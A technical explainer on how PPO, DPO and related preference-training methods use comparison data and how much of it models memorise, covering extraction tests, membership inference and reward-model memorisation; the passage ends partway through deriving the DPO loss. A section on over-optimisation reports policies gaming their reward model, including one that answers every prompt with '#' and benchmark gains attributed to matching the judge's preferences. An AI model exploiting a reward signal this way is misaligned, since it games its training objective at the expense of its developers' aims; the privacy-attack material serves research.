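# PPO, DPO, TDPO and token-level rewards: how each method trains on preference data and how much of it the model memorises

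## Preference data, the shared training goal, and what counts as memorisation

Developers often finish training a language model on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to produce responses people prefer. Several methods can use the same comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, uses them to train a separate scoring model, called a reward model, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared responses. Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO) adds a limit on how far the model may drift at each token (a word or piece of a word). Other methods score or weight individual tokens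 instead of whole responses.

Preference data can contain private or expensive material, so it matters how much of it the finished model memorises. The choice of training method seems to affect the amount. In the two studies that have compared the approaches, models trained through a reward model leaked less preference data than models trained on it directly. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with DPO. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compares a variant of REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO, with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. TDPO and the token-level reward methods appear to be untested, so any claim about their leakage is for now a prediction from how they work.

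### Tokens, log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time. The word "learning" may be a single token, or it may be two, "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain in their tutorial. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

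$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi$, when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is extremely small for a response of several hundred tokens. In practice, researchers therefore work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response. Because it is a sum, it is also easy to see which tokens account for a change.

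Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of each token in those responses. This trains the model to imitate, rewarding it for giving more probability to the exact text. The examples show only what to do. Pappu and colleagues point out that a negative signal is hard to give this way, which is one reason to collect comparisons between responses.

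### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for which response was preferred. The usual notation is $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one, so the order of the responses gives the label. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt is a question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one is advice to say that the student was busy and that professors "have to deal with it".

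The label is a single bit that records a person's judgement. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, argue that it is often the only private part of the record. In one summarisation dataset, the prompts are public Reddit posts and a model wrote the candidate summaries, so only the annotator's choice needs protection. On a politically charged prompt, that choice can expose the annotator's stance, beliefs or membership of a group. In finance, according to *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), labels may reveal a labeller's investment strategy and appetite for risk. The same paper notes that one person typically contributes many labels, so a guarantee that covers each label separately protects that person less than it seems to.

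The text can also be sensitive. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years earlier and asks about switching medication. The prompt doesn't name the person, but the combination of details may identify them. One of the two candidate responses repeats the age range and the diagnosis, so a leaked response could reveal much of the prompt. Pappu and colleagues add a commercial concern, since human-labelled data is expensive to collect and companies often gather it continuously from users' interactions.

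Jiang and colleagues would protect only the label, while Cho and Sun would protect the whole record. They disagree mostly about whom the protection is for. For a hired annotator who rates public text, only the label is private, but a user whose own conversation became training data could have the whole record exposed, so the broader standard seems right for that kind of data.

### From comparisons to a training goal

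To train on labels, a method needs some account of how a label comes about. PPO and DPO, in their standard forms, both use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

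Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Zeng and colleagues also give the formula a behavioural interpretation, taken from the literature on human choice, in which a person perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Two labellers may therefore disagree about the same pair without either making a mistake.

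The second ingredient is a statement of what the finished policy should achieve. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the same objective that earlier work had pursued with PPO:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

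Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second charges for drift. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and for a given prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

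The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model considered unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from, even when moving away would earn more reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

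This objective averages over text that the policy itself produces. The comparisons enter only through the reward $r$, so the stored responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ do not appear in it. This matters for memorisation because PPO optimises the objective in that form, while DPO rewrites it as a loss that contains the policy's log-probabilities for the stored responses. DPO therefore trains the model directly on their exact text. Feng and colleagues give this difference as the main intuition for expecting DPO to leak more than PPO.

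### A toy pair

To compare the methods, suppose that the chosen response to a prompt is the two tokens A, c and the rejected response is B, d. Suppose also that training changes only the probabilities of the second tokens, c and d, and that $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Response | First token, before and after | Second token, before and after | Whole response, reference model | Whole response, trained policy |
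|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: A, c | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rejected: B, d | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The reference model gives the rejected response twice the probability of the chosen one. After training, the chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one. The natural log-probability of the chosen response rises by 0.69 and that of the rejected response falls by 1.39, with both changes coming entirely from the second token. The total probability of all other second tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after A and rises from 0.6 to 0.9 after B.

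### Measuring memorisation

The probability of the chosen response doubled in this example, but that alone does not establish whether the trained policy memorised it. Researchers assess memorisation in at least three ways.

Extraction is the most literal test of memorisation. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training example and checks whether it produces the rest, exactly or nearly. Pappu and colleagues have the model pick its most probable token at each step, and count a match when the normalised edit distance between the output and the rest of the example is at most 0.1. That distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

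A model can reproduce a training example without having memorised it, though. Pappu and colleagues give the example of a code-completion model that receives the prompt `range(10`. Any competent model will add the closing bracket, whether or not it has seen that line before. To avoid counting such cases, they discard targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that the model could largely copy from the prompt.

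Longer matches can also mislead. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model, collected the sequences it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy of them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Much of this came from near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments that the deletion missed, and a stricter filter cut the figure to about 1%. The result therefore mainly shows how hard it is to be sure that a text has been removed, and is weaker evidence that models can invent training text from nothing. Some of the surviving sequences, such as counting patterns, were predictable.

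Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, address the same problem without retraining. They test whether a continuation is likely only after its own training prefix or also after many unrelated ones. If it is likely after many prefixes, the model may produce it because it is common, as when it completes "The murder was committed by" with the placeholder name "John Doe". In the largest Llama and OPT models examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label memorised were consistent with being statistically common. The test requires less computation than a more direct measure, and the two had a correlation of 0.71 when compared on 50 sequences and a small model. This is decent evidence that many sequences labelled memorised may simply be common, but it does not establish the exact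 percentages.

The more direct measure is counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define as the part of a model's success on an example that disappears when the example is left out of training. For a training example $z$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni z}\big[M(A(S), z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni z}\big[M(A(S'), z)\big]$$

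where $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the data that do and do not contain $z$, $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on $S$, and $M$ is its performance on $z$, for instance the share of tokens it predicts correctly. In the toy case, suppose a policy trained on all the other pairs but not this one gives c a probability of 0.38 after A. With probability as the performance measure, the pair itself then accounts for only 0.02 of the rise, and the rest reflects a general preference that the other pairs taught. If that policy had stayed at 0.2, the whole rise would count as memorisation. A comparison with the reference model alone cannot tell these situations apart.

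The drawback is that this takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. Pappu and colleagues instead use a single fixed control model that never saw any of the test examples. They count an example as memorised when the trained model reproduces it and the control does not.

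Counterfactual scores can fall as text becomes easier to extract. A model is more likely to reproduce a text that has many near-copies in the data, but removing one copy makes little difference. Among documents with near-duplicates in a news dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of -0.39 between the number of copies and the counterfactual score. In preference data, a phrase repeated across hundreds of responses may therefore be easy to extract even though no single pair is responsible for it.

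Membership inference is a less demanding test of memorisation than reproduction. The attacker already has a candidate example and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game in which a referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or a fresh one from the same source, and the attacker has to say which it is. Usually the attacker computes a score, such as the log-probability the model assigns to the text, and answers "member" when the score passes a threshold. With preference data, the candidate may be a prompt with one response or the whole preference pair, and Feng and colleagues treat these as separate attacks.

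Each threshold gives a true-positive rate, the share of training examples that the attack catches, and a false-positive rate, the share of unused examples that it wrongly flags. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second, and it summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random training example scores above a random unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

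An average like AUROC can hide serious harm. An attack that identifies one training example in a thousand with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUROC barely above 0.5, although it completely breaches the privacy of the people behind those few examples. Conversely, Carlini and colleagues found that a simple attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall but caught no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two newer attacks with the same AUROC, about 0.81, and finds one much stronger when false positives must be rare.

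None of this quite covers whether the preference label stays secret. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses but not which one was preferred. Extracting the text would tell this attacker nothing new, so a model could pass every extraction test and still reveal which response a person chose.

Membership inference can also identify training texts that are very hard to extract. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be in a small model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. As *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains,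 successful extraction shows that a text was in the training data, but a text can be in the training data even if attempts to extract it fail.

The two head-to-head studies measured different things, so neither result can substitute for the other. Pappu and colleagues measured reproduction, using a control model to screen out chance matches, while Feng and colleagues measured membership inference. There is little other evidence; *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites one study of each type in its review of preference-data leakage.

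## PPO: learning through a separate reward model

PPO is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm whose update rule does not use preference data. The developer first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then freezes it and uses it to score responses that the policy writes during its own training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one implementation in detail, for a 13-billion-parameter model called Tülu 2.

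### Training the reward model

A language model ends in a layer that gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, the developer swaps that layer for one that outputs a single number. The network then reads a prompt and a complete response and returns a score $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over the preference data:

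$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's lead. When the two responses in the toy pair have equal scores, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient magnitude is 0.5. Once the chosen response leads by 3, both are about 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the lead on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

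The network receives the full text of both responses as input, so it can memorise them, and developers limit the number of passes it makes over the data. Ivison and colleagues train for one epoch, which is a single pass. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere, describes reward models as prone to "high memorisation", with performance collapsing on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trains first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. Ordinary language models show a similar trend without the collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorisation grew with the number of epochs, and that it rose consistently throughout training for 59% of the news articles examined.

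### Sampling and scoring

The policy starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. At each step, Ivison and colleagues draw 64 prompts, generate one response to each with the current policy, and score the responses with the reward model. The training is on-policy because the responses come from the current policy.

The reward model gives one score for the whole response, but PPO treats each token as a separate action and needs a reward for each. The usual solution is to add the score to the last token's reward and to charge every token for drift from the reference model:

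$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x, y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, uses this per-token penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

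Suppose the policy samples the toy response A, c and gives c a probability of 0.4, against 0.2 under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty on c is 0.07. If the reward model scores the response at 1, the reward is 0 for A and 0.93 for c. The KL term can also give a single token a small bonus. For example, if the policy samples B, d after cutting the probability of d from 0.4 to 0.1, the term adds 0.14 to the reward for d. The sum of the log-ratios in a response, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence in the training goal.

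Generating responses takes more than 95% of the training time in this implementation. After roughly ten hours of reward-model training, a PPO run took three days on 256 Google TPU chips. DPO took nine hours on the same dataset. With the same starting model and preference data, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across five datasets. It was ahead in reasoning, coding and safety, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness.

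### Advantages and the clipped update

A reward of 0.93 means little by itself, because an easy prompt might earn 2 on average. PPO therefore trains another network, the value network $V$, to predict how much reward is still to come from a partly written response. The advantage of a token is the reward that actually followed, minus this prediction:

$$A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t}), \qquad G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

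The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in Ivison and colleagues' runs, so later rewards count in full. If the value network had predicted 0.5 after A, the advantage of c would be 0.43, and training would make c more likely in that position. In practice, developers use generalised advantage estimation, which reduces noise by blending the observed rewards with the value network's predictions at later tokens. The value network trains alongside the policy by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the observed returns.

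The policy then changes its token probabilities by minimising a clipped loss, which Zeng and colleagues give in this form, apart from an average over the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

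Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ gave a token a probability of 0.4. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.48 doesn't reduce the loss any further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering its probability below 0.32. The clip restrains how far the policy moves on one batch of responses, while the KL penalty restrains its total distance from the reference model.

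The clip only matters when the developer takes several steps on the same batch. Ivison and colleagues found that repeated passes over a batch made training unstable, and their default is one step per batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is then exactly 1 when they compute the gradient, so the clip does nothing and the update amounts to REINFORCE with a learned baseline. REINFORCE raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that gradients in language-model training are not noisy enough to justify PPO's limits on each update. They also describe two newer, related methods, RLOO and GRPO, which drop the value network and compare several responses to the same prompt.

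Pappu and colleagues tested a variant of REINFORCE for leakage, while Feng and colleagues tested PPO. The two algorithms turn scores into updates differently, but both train on sampled text and use the preference data only through the scores. The REINFORCE results are therefore probably a fair guide to PPO, although nobody seems to have directly compared leakage between the two.

### When the score stops tracking quality

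PPO moves the policy towards any text the reward model scores highly, including text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. At some point, higher scores no longer mean better text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which a higher learned reward goes with a lower true reward.

In the best-known experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the preference pairs, a proxy reward model was trained on those labels, and the policy was trained against the proxy. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. Larger policies gained less from this training than smaller ones and over-optimised by about the same amount.

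In the same experiment, adding the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at the same divergence. The penalty seems to affect how far the policy drifts more than whether the drift is useful. How far the policy can safely drift should depend on the preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws* notes that earlier work varied the size of the dataset without finding an explicit law for its effect.

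Ivison and colleagues saw the same problem on ordinary benchmarks. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as they weakened the penalty. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a weaker penalty improved performance. Scores on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark kept improving at the weakest setting, while accuracy on maths problems fell. They attributed the improvement to GPT-4 judging the benchmark, since the reward model had also been trained on GPT-4's preferences.

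In Pappu and colleagues' code-completion experiments, a very weak penalty produced a policy that answered every prompt with the single character `#`. In one part of their data, every example was labelled positive and 40% to 50% of the lines were comments, which begin with `#` in Python. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. The output reveals a general property of the data without reproducing any particular line. A reward model can evidently pass on a common pattern strongly even when it passes on little of any one example.

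### Where each part of a pair goes

Because neither stored response appears in PPO's loss, a pair's two texts affect the policy only indirectly. They change the weights $\phi$, the weights change the scores of sampled responses, and the scores change the policy. If $\phi_{-z}$ stands for the weights that training would have produced without the pair $z$, its entire effect on the score of a sampled response $y$ is

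$$r_\phi(x, y) - r_{\phi_{-z}}(x, y)$$

The reward is one number per sampled response, and the policy wrote that response itself. Pappu and colleagues describe the reward as a low-information signal for this reason. The value network makes a prediction at every token, and Ivison and colleagues initialise it with the reward model's weights, so it starts with whatever the reward model learned from the preference pairs. Its predictions are still only numbers attached to the policy's own text.

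The preference label may pass from the reward model to the policy more easily than the wording of the responses. The label determines which response the reward model learns to score higher, and the reward model can then score similar responses higher too. If this shifts the policy even modestly towards responses like the chosen one, an attacker who already has both texts might be able to infer the label.

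Prompts can reach the policy more directly than the stored responses do. According to Ivison and colleagues, most earlier work draws the prompts for PPO either from the reward model's training data or from a general pool of user queries. In their own comparison of PPO with DPO, they reuse the preference dataset's prompts. The policy then receives the exact prompt text as input, although the loss covers only the tokens of its response. Pappu and colleagues found that policies can memorise such prompts, though they rarely did. Cho and Sun note that prompts in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, can resemble real messages about health, legal or financial matters. Keeping the stored responses out of PPO therefore doesn't rule out the policy memorising a user's sensitive question.

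The policy can also memorise text through next-token training done before or alongside PPO. In a study of reward models discussed below, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova begin with supervised fine-tuning on all the chosen responses. Preparing a policy this way trains it on the exact wording of those responses before PPO starts, and Pappu and colleagues found that much of what a model memorises in fine-tuning remains after reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT models were trained with PPO-ptx, which mixes next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates to recover performance lost on standard benchmarks. This directly reinforces stored text from the pretraining corpus, but not from the preference pairs.

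### How often the policy would sample a stored response

PPO can reinforce the exact text of a stored response only if the policy happens to write it. Suppose the response has 100 tokens and the policy gives each one a probability of 0.5, which is fairly generous for free-form text. The probability of sampling the whole response is

$$0.5^{100} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-31}$$

or about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Ivison and colleagues' main comparison used at most 60,908 prompts, with one response per prompt and one pass over the prompts, so each stored response had a single chance to come up.

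The result depends heavily on length and predictability:

| Average probability per token | 10-token response | 100-token response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | once in about 1,000 tries | once in about $10^{30}$ tries |
| 0.9 | once in about 3 tries | once in about 38,000 tries |
| 0.99 | nearly every time | once in about 3 tries |

A policy may well sample a one-line answer that matches a stored one. It may also sample a long response that is almost entirely predictable, such as boilerplate or text memorised in an earlier stage. The model could already produce such text before PPO, so a match is poor evidence that the preference data leaked.

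This protection comes from the limits of PPO's sampling, not from the training goal. The goal's exact solution, given by Zeng and colleagues, multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.05, as in most of Ivison and colleagues' runs, a score of 3.5 multiplies a probability by about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ before the rescaling. If the stored 100-token response scored 3.5 and every other response scored 0, the ideal policy would produce the stored text about two-thirds of the time. PPO is very unlikely to find that policy because it would first have to sample the text.

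PPO might get around those limits because the policy changes as it trains, while the figure of $10^{30}$ assumes a fixed policy that has to produce the whole response at once. If the reward model gave a higher score for each phrase that matched the stored response, PPO could reinforce the matching phrases one by one and approach the full text. The reward model would have to score near-copies consistently above other good answers, which training on pairs doesn't obviously encourage. Pappu and colleagues found very little reward-model training text in their policies' output, so PPO probably rarely reconstructs responses this way.

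### What reward models memorise

Text that never reaches the policy may still have affected the reward model. Pappu and colleagues checked how their reward models scored code examples containing file paths. Reward models that had trained on the examples clearly separated those with positive labels from those with negative labels, while one that had never trained on them gave both groups similar scores.

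That shows that the models fit the data well, but not that they memorised individual examples. The positive examples all contained one of 100 invented file paths with personal-looking details, such as a person's name, and each path appeared in about 15 examples. Models that had only learned a general rule to score such paths highly would have produced the same separation.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use counterfactual memorisation to study what reward models memorise, and they know of no earlier study of the subject. They used two collections of conversations in which people rated the answers to their own prompts. In PRISM, about 1,400 users scored responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, which yields 57,900 pairs. In the part of COMMUNITY that they used, about 770 users each time picked the best of four responses from a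 single Llama model, which yields 137,000 pairs.

For each dataset, the researchers trained the same kind of reward model on 25 overlapping subsets, starting from the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other 5. Training memorisation is the average probability that the models trained on a pair assign to the human's choice. Test generalisation is the same average for the models trained without that pair. The pair's counterfactual memorisation is its training memorisation minus its test generalisation.

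If a pair has a training value of 0.95 and a test value of 0.90, the reward model would have ranked it correctly even without training on it. If the values are 0.95 and 0.30, the correct ranking depends on having trained on the pair. Most pairs had high values on both measures, and strongly memorised pairs were rare.

To see which pairs were memorable, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They then trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation values from these features and estimated how much each feature contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.

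The reward models tended to memorise easy pairs. When a user strongly preferred one response, the models did much better on the pair if they had trained on it. Their performance on unseen pairs hardly depended on the strength of the preference, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and save memorisation for close or controversial ones. They link it to the Bradley-Terry loss, which a model can safely lower by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly.

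Some of this pattern could come from the experimental design. The loss for PRISM included the size of the user's preference, which may by itself have tied training performance to preference size. This is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss did not include preference size. But COMMUNITY has no numerical ratings, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered. Where those users disagreed, one reward model with no information about the user can't match everyone's choice, however much it memorises, so low memorisation on divisive pairs is partly unavoidable.

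The reward models also learned incidental features of how the data was produced. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models were never given the language models' names, but apparently learned their styles, and had to memorise cases in which a usually popular model lost. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users' English and topics looked no different from other users', but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models were memorising something specific to this group.

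The reward models relied on general cues such as length and compliance to score unseen pairs. They gave higher scores to longer, more complex and more obliging responses, and had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, a typical strongly memorised pair had a very brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorise refusals and cases where a user preferred a response in a language other than English.

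These short answers are an exception to the sampling argument. A policy will almost never generate a particular 100-token response by chance, but it can easily generate a one-word reply. PPO may therefore be able to sample and reinforce the chosen text of some of the pairs that leave the clearest individual trace in a reward model. A single word reveals little text, but on a sensitive question it could reveal a user's opinion.

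The study's estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each test value rests on only five runs. The associations between features and memorisation may not be causal. Verhoeven and colleagues also held out whole users instead of single pairs, so the difference for a pair partly reflects the rest of that user's data. They argue that this matters little because memorisation varied much more within users than between them.

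The length of training probably matters more in practice. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the reward models for three epochs to study memorisation, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and then fell to 63% and 69%. Stopping after one epoch would probably reduce memorisation. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 2% of the total. Earlier studies found that LoRA leads to less memorisation than training the full model, so full training would probably have produced more. A check with a three-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, with slightly more memorisation, but the researchers make no claim about models above ten billion parameters.

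### Releasing the policy or the reward model

A finished policy runs without the reward model, so a developer can release the policy and keep the reward model private. Outsiders can then sample text from the policy and, if its weights are open, compute the probability it gives to any response. They can detect what the reward model memorised only to the extent that it changed the policy.

A public reward model would allow a more direct test. An outsider could enter a prompt with two candidate responses and compare their scores. An unusually large gap would suggest that the pair was in the training data, and the higher score would suggest which response the annotator chose. Recovering unknown text would be harder, because the reward model outputs only a number and the attacker would have to search for wording that scores suspiciously high.

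Such a test would need a baseline, because an attacker could often guess a person's choice even if that person's data had never been used. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models correctly ranked 63% of unseen PRISM pairs and 69% of unseen COMMUNITY pairs. Only accuracy above those rates would be evidence of a leak from the training data.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, warn that an attack at any step of the pipeline might reveal private information about labellers, but there appears to be no published membership attack on a reward model itself. Feng and colleagues attack the aligned policy, and *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* audits post-trained language models. It introduces LiRA-J, which adapts Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack to preference data.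 The attack compares a model's behaviour on an example with that of other models trained with and without that example.

The 25 reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study are close to what an attacker would need for this comparison, so their results suggest roughly how well an attack would work. It would probably fail for most pairs, because a reward model gives them similar scores whether or not they were in its training data. It should work best on pairs with high counterfactual memorisation, which often come from people whose choices went against the general pattern, such as a user who preferred a one-word answer or a refusal.

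## DPO: training directly on the compared responses

DPO trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model or responses sampled during training. It computes the log-probability that the policy gives each stored response and adjusts the policy so that the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues derived this procedure from the goal that PPO optimises. The two methods have the same best policy under ideal conditions, which real preference data rarely meet.

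### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt, the shared training goal is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A little algebra puts it in a more useful form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big)$$

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

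Only the last term of the first line, the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$, depends on the policy $\pi$. It is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

The obstacle is the partition function $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it requires adding up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are about $10^{510}$ different responses of exactly 100 tokens.

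Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The partition function is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is a formula for the probability of a person's choice that contains only the optimal policy and the reference model. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable:

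$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$$

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

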